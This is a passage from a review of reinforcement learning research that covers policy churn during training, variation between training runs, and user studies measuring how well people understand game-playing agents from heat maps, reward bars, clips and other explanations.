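| Maze | 4.69 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 | 9.77 |
| CoinRun | 8.92 | 8.42 | 8.21 | 8.84 | 9.51 |

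Agents with sparse attention scored nearly three times as high as agents with ordinary attention in Dodgeball, where an agent mostly needs to react to what is near it. The gain in Maze was small, which makes sense if finding a route requires most of the picture, and in CoinRun the sparse agents did no better than a plain convolutional network. In Maze and Heist, the sparse agents still scored about half as high in new levels as in training.

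Part of the improvement comes from better learning rather than better transfer. In Dodgeball, sparse attention also raised the score on the training levels, from 5.33 with ordinary attention to 13.24. It kept 83% of its training score in new levels, compared with 72% for ordinary attention, so transfer improved, but much less than the raw scores did.

The new levels also come from the same generator as the training levels, so in CoinRun the coin is still at the far right. An agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end would score as well as one that seeks it. Testing whether sparse attention prevents this shortcut would require levels with the coin placed elsewhere.

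## Measurements repeated across training updates and training runs

Researchers test agents in altered games after training. During training, every update changes the network's weights, and a second run with different random starting weights produces a different network. Researchers have measured both kinds of variation, usually by giving two networks the same positions and comparing the actions they choose.

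### How much one update changes a policy

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, define the policy change in a state *s* as

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|,

where π(a|s) is the probability of action *a* before the update and π′(a|s) is its probability afterwards. Suppose the probabilities of three actions move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the policy change is 0.1. A tenth of the probability has moved from one action to another.

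For an agent that always takes the action with the highest value, the policy change in each state is either 0 or 1. If the value of "left" falls from 10.1 to 10.0 while the value of "right" rises from 10.0 to 10.1, the probabilities go from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the policy change is 1, although each value moved by only 0.1. The average over many states is the share of states in which the preferred action changed.

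Schaul and colleagues measured this average in 15 Atari games, with three training runs per game. They took positions from the agent's stored experience and compared each network with the frozen copy that supplies its training targets, whenever that copy was exactly one update old. DoubleDQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimated values, changed its preferred action in about 9% of positions per update. R2D2, which has a memory and learns from 192 copies of the game at once, did so in about 6%.

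Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for an agent's preferred action to change in 10% of positions. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured figure is about one. At that rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in the average position.

Much of this change does not improve scores. Late in training, when scores were flat, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of positions with each update.

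The share of positions where R2D2's preferred action differed from an earlier network's usually levelled off between 20% and 60%, and was not much higher after 100 updates than after 20. If each update changed the preferred action in a random 6% of positions and none ever switched back, about 71% would differ after 20 updates and nearly all after 100. The preferred action therefore probably switches back and forth in some positions and stays the same in others.

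### What causes policy churn

The churn does not seem to come mainly from harmless switches between buttons that do the same thing. R2D2 chooses among 18 joystick actions in every game, even Pong, where the only distinct effects are moving up, moving down and staying still. Yet churn was similar in games with few equivalent actions and games with many. Schaul and colleagues also gave the agent three copies of every action, 54 in all, and found no sign that it switched mainly between copies.

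Small gaps between action values contribute to churn. The researchers tried advantage learning, which lowers the values of all actions except the preferred one. This widened the gaps, so a larger error was needed to reverse a preference, and churn fell substantially.

Shifting data is another possible cause, since a change in the policy also changes what the agent learns from next. To test this, Schaul and colleagues trained agents normally for 50 million frames and then let a frozen copy do all the playing. The network that kept learning from the copy's games still had high churn. Replacing Q-learning's moving targets with the rewards the copy had collected also made little difference.

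The number of trainable layers had the largest effect on churn. When only the last layer could change, the network's values were weighted sums of fixed features, and churn was much lower than when more layers could change. Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that churn requires both a deep network, in which every update can affect every position, and noisy updates, such as those based on a few dozen positions.

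In a toy game called Catch, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch a falling ball. While the ball is high, several moves are equally good because there is time to correct them. When the ball is diagonally next to the paddle, only one move will catch it. Across 1,000 runs, agents kept changing their moves long after they had learned to play perfectly, but mostly in positions where the choice did not matter. They changed the critical moves less and less often.

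A rule for avoiding an immediate hazard could therefore persist through heavy churn, since the wrong move near a hazard has a much lower value than the right one. But Catch is far simpler than a platform game, and the Atari measurements do not separate dangerous positions from safe ones, so an average of 5% could include many harmless changes and a few fatal ones.

### How churn can help exploration

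DQN agents take random actions to explore. Without these, an agent with fixed weights would play a nearly deterministic Atari game almost the same way every time. The DoubleDQN agent updates its weights every 16 frames, and after each update it prefers a different action in many positions. These changes, called churn, keep it from repeating the same game even without random actions.

Schaul and colleagues tested this by turning off DoubleDQN's random actions after the first 2% of training. The agents still learned well in many games. In a second variant, the agent kept its random actions but chose its other moves with a copy of the network that was updated only every 120,000 frames. This removed most of the churn from its play and sometimes lowered its scores. When the researchers removed both sources of variety, performance collapsed in most games.

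They suggest that churn explores differently from random actions. The agent's next regular move often undoes a random one, whereas a preference changed by churn can last several steps and take the agent somewhere new. Churn also probably swaps actions of similar value, so the agent is less likely to try a deadly one.

Agents seem to need only a small part of this churn, since a copy refreshed about every 1,000 updates gave most of the benefit. But churn alone was not enough for every agent. R2D2 did worse in about half of the games when it took no random actions.

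### How value changes and policy changes feed each other

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, use "churn" for any change in a network's output for inputs outside the batch it has just learned from. Suppose an update corrects the value of action *a* in position *s*. The value of action *b* in another position *u* then changes by approximately

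ΔQ(u, b) ≈ η k δ, with k = ∇Q(u, b) · ∇Q(s, a),

where δ is the error being corrected, η is the size of the learning step, and the gradients are taken with respect to the weights. The number *k* is large when the same weights strongly affect both values.

For example, suppose an update raises the value of "jump" by 0.5 in front of one buzzsaw and, because the weights are shared, also raises it from 10.0 to 10.15 in a second position. If "wait" stays at 10.1 in the second position, the agent now prefers to jump there, although the update used no data from that position.

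In agents with separate policy and value networks, errors in one can spread to the other. When the value network changes, so do the estimates of which actions are good that the policy network learns from. The policy network then changes its choices, including in positions outside the training batch, and those choices affect the value network's next training targets. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect.

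Churn also weakens PPO's limit on policy change. The limit applies only to positions in the current batch, so training on a later batch can still move the action probabilities for positions outside that batch past the limit.

Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, draws a second random batch at each update and adds a penalty to the training objective. For values, the penalty is

λ × mean of [Q_now(s, a) − Q_previous(s, a)]²,

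where Q_previous is the network one update earlier and λ sets the strength. A similar penalty applies to policies. The method doubles the number of positions the network processes per update.

CHAIN was tested with DoubleDQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Without CHAIN's penalty, the share of positions where the preferred action changed rose above 20% within 20 updates. The penalty reduced this share considerably in Breakout. Over six runs, it also raised scores across the games tested, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest.

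The PPO tests used simulated robots instead of games. CHAIN improved the results in most tasks, and the gains were large for big networks. With networks four times the usual width, CHAIN raised the average return from 3,014 to 4,917 for a four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 for a humanoid. In two other methods with separate policy and value networks, reducing policy churn often helped, but reducing value churn helped only slightly.

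These gains can be consistent with the evidence that churn helps exploration. Schaul and colleagues found that agents produce much more churn than they need for exploration, and their advantage-learning agents outperformed ordinary DoubleDQN despite less churn and no random actions. Tang and Berseth's MinAtar agents also still chose one action in ten at random. A moderate reduction in churn could therefore make learning more accurate without leaving the agent stuck in one routine. However, the penalty discourages useful changes as well as useless ones, so the higher scores do not show how much of the original churn was harmful.

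In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), churn appears to affect which route a PPO agent learns. The agent had to cross a set of rooms while random disturbances sometimes pushed it off course. It learned to head for the top rooms even after a push had left it closer to the bottom-left room, from which the lower route was better. The paper attributes this to errors that spread through the value network. Its own method, SV-PPO, evaluates a fixed policy for longer before changing it, and found the best route. An analyst looking only at the finished PPO agent could mistake its avoidance of the bottom room for a response to a hazard there.

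Churn in policy-gradient agents can also fade simply because the learning rate falls. In a preliminary test by Schaul and colleagues, IMPALA agents changed their policies about as much as the other Atari agents, but the change fell to zero as the researchers reduced the learning rate to zero. Tang and Berseth report the same cause for the decline in PPO's churn. Neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the end of such a run will be nearly identical, but only because the updates have become tiny. The policy might change again if training resumed at a normal learning rate.

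### Differences in score between training runs

Separate training runs can produce agents with very different scores. In an experiment by Schaul and colleagues, one DoubleDQN run learned to play Freeway well and two others ended with scores of zero. The two failed runs also had much less churn, so a stable policy can still play badly.

A single trained network's scores can also vary widely from game to game. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents with different random seeds for each of three methods and five Atari games. A seed is a number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. After training, each agent played 100 games with its weights fixed. In some cases all ten agents had similar score distributions, so someone comparing two single games could easily mistake the difference for one between training runs.

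In Breakout, the PPO agents' scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. The mean was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error was calculated over all 1,000 games, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 100. The mean is estimated precisely, but it is a poor predictor of the score in any single game.

A2C agents' scores in Q*bert, a game of hopping around a pyramid of cubes, fell into two separate clusters. The mean score of 2,425 lay between the clusters, and few games ended with a score near it. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when Clary and colleagues combined the scores of different agents. They therefore recommend reporting the full distribution of scores for several runs.

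Just as similar scores can hide different rules, the same rule can lead to different scores if chance events differ.

### Differences in features and actions

In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) collected agents trained with seven methods on 55 Atari games. For the agents they trained themselves, they did at least three runs per method in each game. All the agents share the same basic network design, which makes their features easier to compare.

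The researchers found a unit that responded to submarines in Seaquest, in the third convolutional layer of an agent trained with Ape-X, a variant of DQN. They checked this by collecting the image patches that activated the unit most strongly. They found no such unit in agents trained by two evolutionary methods, where the activity seemed more spread out. In the first layer, networks trained with gradients gave more weight to the current frame than to earlier ones, while the evolved networks did not clearly favor any frame.

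These comparisons are mainly between training methods. The submarine unit comes from one agent, and Such and colleagues did not establish whether every Ape-X run produces one or whether the agent needs it to avoid submarines. They state that each run learns its own representation, so they compared runs using the console's memory instead of the networks' activity. As with the small Flappy Bird networks, different weights can still produce the same behaviour.

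Such and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify an agent's training method from single frames of its play. Their average score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in several other games. In Seaquest, the classifiers often confused A2C with the two evolutionary methods, whose agents had settled into the same poor strategy. The classifiers were tested on a fifth of the frames collected from the agents, so they may partly have recognized individual agents instead of a style common to each method.

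*An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (2021) tries to identify individual agents by comparing their actions in similar positions. It uses 20 agents, five seeds from each of four DQN-type methods, in seven Atari games. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that grouping the screens with a learned, layered description identified agents most accurately in most of the games. Both works treat every run as a separate playing style. But Atari games have little randomness, so the measure may identify an agent by a habitual sequence of moves rather than by a different way of handling hazards.

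Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) compared training runs more directly in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They trained agents for Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout with PQN, a recent Q-learning method, and measured how often the agents from each pair of runs chose the same action in positions from recorded expert games. Rounding the action values to a fixed grid increased agreement, but regularization, which restrains the weights during training, was not enough by itself. Combining the two kept the higher agreement without a clear loss of score.

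Eaton and colleagues attribute part of the original disagreement to small differences between action values. Suppose the agent from one run assigns 10.1 to "left" and 10.0 to "right", and the agent from another run has the values reversed. Rounding to the nearest 0.5 makes all four values 10.0. If both agents break ties by taking the first action on the list, they now choose the same action, although neither has learned anything new. Agents can also agree on a bad action, as happened in Breakout when the researchers used rounding alone.

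The newest of these studies, *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), measures agreement over whole probability distributions. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained ten agents for each of 18 simulated movement tasks. Ordinary training produced high returns but very different policies. In one task, a simulated cheetah started with a small hop after one training run, a walk after another and a medium hop after a third.

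Their method, QED, trains two value networks within each run. Where the two disagree, it spreads the policy's probability more evenly over the actions. For the two runs that value "left" and "right" at 10.1 and 10.0 in opposite orders, the policies differ by 1 on the measure of policy change if each run always takes its highest-valued action. If each run instead divides its values by a "temperature" of 1 and applies softmax, the probabilities are about (0.525, 0.475) and (0.475, 0.525), and the policies differ by only 0.05.

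QED reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100, with little loss of return in most settings. At the strictest setting, returns fell by about 5% with one underlying algorithm and by more than 10% with another. Spreading the probabilities makes any two policies look more alike, so Hussing and colleagues also compared the actions taken during play. Those actions had also become more similar, and all the cheetahs now began with a wide jump. The experiments did not include games with gaps or hazards.

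None of these studies tests whether the same rule about a hazard recurs across seeds. The newer ones compare actions rather than internal features, and they average over positions in which the choice may not matter. The altered Atari games described earlier do not answer this question either, because Blüml and colleagues pooled the results of three separately trained agents for each method, and a large average drop in performance does not show that all three had learned the same shortcut.

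To compare agents directly, researchers could place a buzzsaw at ten distances from the character and record each agent's probability of jumping. Suppose one agent starts to jump when the buzzsaw is two steps away and another when it is three steps away. They would agree at nine of the ten distances and might have the same score, but the difference could show up if the character moved slightly faster. Researchers could then remove each agent's buzzsaw detector to see whether similar behaviour depends on similar features.

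### What an explanation of one saved network covers

A network with frozen weights always computes the same output from the same observation, or from the same sequence of observations if it has a memory. A PPO agent may still choose different moves in the same position, because it draws them at random from fixed probabilities. Churn occurs only during training, so it cannot change a finished agent's policy. An explanation that is correct for the saved network therefore remains correct as long as the weights don't change.

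An explanation that fits one checkpoint is less certain to fit the next, especially if it concerns a choice between actions of nearly equal value. An explanation of why the agent jumps is more likely to last if jumping is worth 9 and walking into the buzzsaw is worth 2. Reporting this gap with the explanation would help readers judge how likely it is to last. A small change in the last layer can reverse a close decision while leaving a buzzsaw detector intact, so a reversed choice doesn't mean that the network has lost the feature. Analysts can check whether the choice and the detector persist by repeating their tests on several checkpoints. Such and colleagues published checkpoints from different stages of training for this kind of comparison.

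Details such as a channel's number have no reason to carry over from one training run to the next. A broader mechanism may recur if the game and the training method favour it. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels in four further Sokoban runs, and separately trained CoinRun agents ran past the coin when researchers moved it. Neither result guarantees that another run will produce the same channels or behaviour.

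The number of runs limits how general such a claim can be. If a shortcut appears in three out of three independent runs, the share of all runs that produce it could still be as low as 37%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten out of ten would raise this lower limit to 74%. A detailed study of a single network can show that training sometimes produces a mechanism, but not how often.

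## Studies of what human observers understand

An explanation can describe a network correctly and still mislead readers about what the agent will do. Researchers test for this by giving explanations to people, most of them without training in AI, and measuring what they then know about the agent.

### Ratings, predictions and goals

Researchers measure understanding by asking people to rate how well they understand the agent, to predict its next action, or to identify its goal or fault. The same person can score high on one measure and low on another. Suppose someone watches a CoinRun agent play ordinary levels while a heat map highlights the coin. She may give her understanding the top rating and correctly predict that the agent will run right, but wrongly conclude that its goal is to reach the coin.

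Most research on explaining agents includes no such test. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey of 74 papers, of which only 16 included a user study.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers who do consult people rely too much on ratings. A rating records what someone thinks of an explanation, not whether it helps. It may also depend on the wording of the question and on who answers it. Gyevnar and Towers recommend adding tasks with a right answer, such as:

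- predicting the agent's next action, or its next few
- choosing its goal from a list, after researchers have trained a separate agent for each goal
- predicting its next sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge
- finding a change to the game that would make the agent act differently

Each task has drawbacks. Next-action questions are easy to score, but people can often guess the answer, and one action reveals little about a game of a thousand steps. Goal questions require several trained agents, and researchers have not agreed on a definition of a sub-goal. Gyevnar and Towers still recommend collecting ratings, because people who are confident and wrong may be worse off than people who received no explanation. They also recommend a comparison group that receives no explanations, since people may do well from the game alone.

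Qian and colleagues included both kinds of measure in their study of surrogate policies. In one task, participants were given a position from an Atari game and the readable surrogate policy, and worked out which action the policy led to. In another, they watched paired clips of the original agent and the surrogate and rated their trust in each. The first task tests whether people can follow the surrogate's rules, not whether they understand the original agent's network.

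### Spotting a planted fault

A 2018 experiment by Greydanus and colleagues gave an encouraging result for heat maps. They showed 31 students videos of two of their Breakout agents, one that relied on hint pixels revealing an expert's moves and one that relied on the game itself. The students answered questions and then watched the same videos with heat maps.

Before seeing the maps, 11 students thought the sound agent had the more robust strategy, and 15 thought the faulty agent did. After seeing them, 18 chose the sound agent and eight chose the faulty one, and 21 said that the faulty agent mainly used the hint pixels.

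Every student saw the plain videos first, so part of the change could come from seeing the agents twice. But students who switched generally said they did so because of "the green dots" marked on the faulty agent's screen, which suggests the maps caused the change.

Heat maps were well suited to revealing this fault, because a student could find it just by noticing where the map lit up. The students learned less from the maps about the agent without the fault. The share who named the ball as its main source of information fell from 42% to 32%. Greydanus and colleagues say this was probably because the map also marked the paddle and the bricks.

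### Predicting the next move

Iyer and colleagues, also in 2018, tested object heat maps for a Ms. Pac-Man agent on 40 people. In a matching task, each person watched a five-second clip twice and decided whether three heat maps came from it. If they thought the maps matched, they also had to explain the agent's move. Their matching answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first ten trials to 65.5% in the last ten.

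Matching a map to a clip requires less understanding than predicting a move. In the prediction task, each clip ended just before the agent had to choose a direction. Half the participants then saw three heat maps from the end of the clip, and the other half saw three ordinary screenshots. The heat-map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

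The heat-map group saw the maps instead of the screenshots, so they had no clear picture of the walls and objects. The similar scores therefore don't rule out that adding a heat map to a screenshot would help.

The averages also hide differences between the ten situations. The screenshot group did better in one and the heat-map group in two. In one of those two, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets, and it went down. In the screenshot group, 75% expected it to turn left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the heat-map group, 60% correctly predicted that it would go down.

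Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared heat maps with *reward bars*. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each decision. It had a separate network for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones. The value of an action was the sum

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a),

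where Q_c is the expected future reward of type *c*. Each bar shows one term of the sum. In an invented case, attacking a fort might be worth 120 for damage to the enemy and −40 for later damage to friends, or 80 in total. If attacking a town is worth 60 and −10, its total is 50. The bars show that the agent prefers the fort despite the greater expected harm to its friends.

The 124 participants had no training in AI. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw heat maps, reward bars, or both. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing any explanation of it, so an explanation could help only with later decisions. No group improved during the session.

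Whether explanations helped depended on the decision. At four of the 14 decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations correctly predicted the agent's action. At three others, the group without explanations did best and the group with both kinds of explanation did worst. At one of these three, a participant with no explanation correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, the friend-or-enemy map and the enemy's health, and got it wrong. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined.

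When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. In one case, 77% of all participants predicted wrongly, often because they expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened its friends.

*CausalXRL* (2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which experts predict plans instead of single moves. They choose which of eight plans they think a strategy-game agent will follow, for example when its enemy is building heavy units. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. One group can look back at earlier positions, while the other gets a causal model of the present situation but can't look back. The experiment therefore can't measure how much the causal model would help someone who could also look back.

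### Describing a strategy

Anderson and colleagues also asked participants to describe how their agent made decisions. People who saw both heat maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. Across all four groups, reward bars clearly improved the descriptions, while the benefit of heat maps was less certain (p = 0.09).

The reward bars revealed one fault that was hard to see in play. The agent's value estimates included heavy penalties for damage to its friends, although it attacked them only when it had no other choice. The estimates still reflected training, when the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random while exploring. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen reward bars.

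Explanations thus improved participants' descriptions of the agent without reliably improving their predictions of its actions. This may be partly because participants earned credit for stating that the agent maximizes its total score, which the reward bars show almost directly. A person can know this and still not know which of two similar forts the agent will attack.

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) studied whether the choice of game clips matters more than heat maps. They recruited 133 people online and trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One received the normal rewards, one received rewards only for power pills, and one received the normal rewards plus a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

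Each participant saw five short clips of each agent. Some saw randomly chosen moments, and others saw moments selected by a program. The program picked moments where the agent's action values differed widely, which suggests that the choice of action mattered, and it avoided near-duplicates. Half of each group saw the clips with heat maps.

Participants then named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent, and the researchers scored their answers against a key written in advance. The table shows the average scores. To compare the agents, participants chose which of two should play on their behalf, for all three possible pairs.

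| Clips | Important objects, no heat maps | Important objects, heat maps | Better agent chosen, no heat maps | Better agent chosen, heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 0.73 | 54% | 65% |
| Selected | 2.50 | 2.55 | 70% | 71% |

Selecting the clips clearly affected the object scores. It also helped people without heat maps choose the better agent, a task in which guessing would be right 50% of the time. No difference between the groups with and without heat maps was statistically significant. With selected clips, heat maps may have improved people's written descriptions of the strategies (p = 0.09), mostly because people noticed that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man.

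Most participants who saw heat maps didn't mention them when they justified their answers. Huber and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to follow a map that changes during a video and don't know what to conclude from it. One participant wondered whether it was better for an AI to look around the board or concentrate on a small area.

A study that asks people which agent is better also needs a clear measure of success. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which also compares Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards, an agent that avoided ghosts survived for 6,490 steps on average but scored only 944 points. The blue-ghost agent survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036 points.

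### Identifying the agent's goal

Towers and colleagues asked people directly what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained four DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- "Eat dots" earned 1 point per dot.
- "Eat energy pills and ghosts" earned 1 point for each power pill and each blue ghost.
- "Survive" earned 0.5 points for every step alive.
- "Lose a life" lost 0.5 points for every step alive, so the best policy was to die quickly.

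The study recruited 100 people online. Each participant answered four questions for each of four explanation methods. Every question had them choose one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. One method showed a clip of the agent in a similar situation from its training. Another described the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, in words and a chart. A third described the agent's next action in a sentence, and the last was a SARFA heat map.

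In the table, "confident answers" includes those that participants marked "confident" or "very confident". Participants rated their understanding of the agent's goal from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct goals | Share of confident answers | Confident answers that were correct | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip from similar training situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Predicted future rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
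| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA heat map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the clips helped participants do clearly better than guessing on every goal. With clips, 44 of the 100 participants identified at least three of the four goals. Nine did so with predicted rewards, eight with next actions, and five with heat maps. About five people in 100 would get at least three right by guessing.

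When shown clips, people recognized the agent that ate power pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the agent that ate dots only 40.5% of the time. They often thought the dot-eating agent was after power pills and ghosts. The two agents' behaviour overlaps, since both move through corridors and eat things.

When shown predicted rewards, participants identified the "lose a life" goal 50.5% of the time and did little better than guessing for the other goals. Only the agent with that goal had negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign. To distinguish the other agents, they had to work out which goal would produce rewards of a given size and frequency.

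With next actions, people correctly identified "survive" 46.5% of the time, but they also chose that answer more than any other, in 144 of 400 cases. Someone who picked "survive" that often without looking at the explanation would be right on 36% of the survival questions, so a preference for that answer explains much of the apparent success. People may find it hard to believe that an agent would try to lose a life.

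For every goal, the most common answer with SARFA heat maps was wrong. For example, 37 of 100 answers about the agent that tried to lose a life said its goal was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues think that networks may rely on different parts of the screen from those people consider important for the same goal, so people misread the maps in a consistent way. But the overall accuracy is close enough to 25% that it could also come from guessing.

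Participants were also overconfident. They marked 859 of their 1,600 answers "confident" or "very confident", but only 38% of these were correct. On questions about next actions, "very confident" answers were correct 20.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Confidence was more informative on questions about clips, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

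Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how accurately they identified goals. They rated their understanding nearly as highly with next actions as with clips, but identified far fewer goals with next actions. Predicted rewards received the lowest ratings but led to the second-highest accuracy. In most cases, Towers and colleagues found no correlation between individual participants' ratings and their accuracy. They report that *GANterfactual-RL* and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), a study of clips and reward bars, also found that participants performed poorly but were confident.

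The comparison between methods has limits. Towers had helped develop the two most successful methods, and both describe future events. The other two concern only the next action, so the goal task tests them on more than they were designed for. The study had no group without explanations, though Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can serve as a baseline. The heat maps did no better than this baseline.

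The successful clips also differ from the other explanations because they show the agent playing. People can infer its goal from its behaviour, much as they would with a human player, but the clips do not show the network's internal reasons. A comparison group that watched ordinary clips would show how much the search for a similar situation contributes to the clips' success. Some participants found the instructions confusing, and Towers and colleagues regret not checking participants' attention throughout the survey.

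### Finding the cause of a failure

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest improvement among these experiments. Its agents make coffee in a small grid world from fictional ingredients such as lava. They have a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after an action.

Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model, which predicts the previous situation from the current one and the action that led to it. If *s*ₜ is the situation and *a*ₜ the action at time *t*, the forward model estimates Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) and the reverse model estimates Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ). The method works in three steps.

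1. A user states which action the agent should have taken.
2. The forward model predicts the situation that this action would have produced.
3. The reverse model works back from there to a situation in which the agent would have chosen the action, and draws it as a picture.

Suppose an agent walks past the place where the stove used to be. The picture might show a stove there, from which the user can learn that the agent needed the stove to be in its old position.

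Seventy people watched four videos in which the agent failed because the experimenters had changed its surroundings. They also saw four snapshots from each video, and 37 of them saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. They had to choose the right object and the right description of what had happened to it, each from four options, so a random guess had a one in 16 chance of getting both right.

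| Change | Correct without pictures | Correct with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Essential object moved | 33.3% | 86.5% |
| Essential object obstructed | 27.3% | 62.2% |
| Essential object removed | 42.4% | 83.8% |
| All four | 26.5% | 64.9% |

People with the pictures took about as long as the others but reported greater satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. The greater trust may not be an advantage, since the participants had just watched the agent fail four times.

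Singh and colleagues deliberately trained agents that could not cope with change, and they trained the world models in the same unchanging surroundings. The generated pictures may therefore have looked much like the original layout. If so, participants could have found the answer by comparing two pictures. Showing another group a picture of the original layout instead of the generated ones would reveal how much of the improvement comes from the agent's expectations.

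Participants had the most trouble with the case that most resembled a shortcut, in which the agent failed when it lost an object that its recipe didn't require. Only 27% of them found the cause, even with the pictures. People may not think to suspect an object that they know is irrelevant to the task.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) studies people working with an agent rather than watching one. Its 38 participants were divided into groups of 10 to 14, which received written explanations, spoken explanations or none. The researchers designed the study to detect large effects, so it could have missed smaller ones. Most participants were experienced gamers, and beginners might need different explanations.

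### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because some tasks required people to infer more than the explanations showed. The hint pixels and the missing stove were visible in the explanations, so people only had to notice them. To predict a move from a heat map, they also had to work out how the marked objects would affect the agent's choice. To identify a goal, they had to imagine how one choice fitted into a whole game. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that people would do well on the others.

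Looking for a fault is still a useful test, because an engineer who wants to know whether an agent relies on the score display may need only a map that marks it. But participants in these experiments already knew that something was wrong. Greydanus and colleagues asked students to compare two agents, one of which was faulty by design, and Singh and colleagues asked participants to find the cause of a failure. Neither experiment shows how often people would notice a fault in an agent that seemed to play well.

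The studies also had conflicting results on ratings. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, the groups with the more helpful explanations were generally more satisfied as well as more accurate, so ratings can sometimes identify the better of two explanations. Towers and colleagues found that ratings can also fail to do so, and that people's feeling of understanding is an unreliable sign that they have the right answer.

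A user study may give a poor result because the explanation misrepresents the network or because people misread an accurate explanation. The study alone can't separate these causes. In their benchmark of heat maps, Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure how convincing the maps look. Researchers could separate the two causes by testing people on a small policy with known rules, so that every explanation can be checked.

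### Why people assume human rules

People often explain an agent's move by giving the reason they would have had for making it. The people who expected Ms. Pac-Man to go for the cherry knew that it was worth points. Those who expected the strategy-game agent to defend its friends were applying a rule that makes sense for a human commander. Iyer and colleagues point out that their agent does not know the game's rules and has only learned to maximize its reward.

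These assumptions persist partly because they often work. An agent rewarded for eating pellets and surviving will usually move towards pellets and away from ghosts, so someone who thinks of it as a hungry player who fears ghosts will predict many of its moves correctly. Such predictions fail when the reward differs from a person's goal, or when the agent has learned to rely on something a person would ignore.

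Experimenters may also encourage this way of thinking. Anderson and colleagues told participants that heat maps were like "where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison makes the maps easier to introduce. But a human player who looks at a ghost usually knows what it is and why it is dangerous, while a network's output can depend on the same pixels without that knowledge.

Atrey and colleagues found that researchers, despite their expertise, had also explained agents' behaviour from heat maps without testing their explanations. In the study by Huber, Weitz and colleagues, participants who had taken a course in AI or done research in it did better at comparing agents when they had heat maps. However, each group included only four or five such people, too few to establish that training helps.

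### Predicting behaviour in an altered game

None of these experiments asked people to predict what an agent would do when two cues that had always appeared together in training were separated. Such a prediction would be the most direct test of whether someone understands the agent's rule.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a related test in which participants read why a group of agents had failed a task on one map, then answered questions about a second map. Overall, they did better on the prediction questions with the new explanations than with an existing method. A second map shows whether people can apply an explanation elsewhere, but it exposes a shortcut only if it separates the misleading cue from the real goal. Singh and colleagues altered their agents' surroundings, but they asked people to diagnose failures that had already happened.

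Similarly, raters scored how readable the CoinRun features were, but nobody tested whether reading those features helped them predict the agent's behaviour.

A suitable experiment could use two CoinRun agents, one trained with the coin always at the end of the level and the other with the coin in random places. Participants would study explanations of both agents' behavior in ordinary levels, then predict whether each would collect a coin placed off the agent's usual route. Someone who assumed that every agent pursues the coin would be right about the second agent but wrong about the first. A comparison group that saw only clips of ordinary play would show whether the explanations improved predictions.
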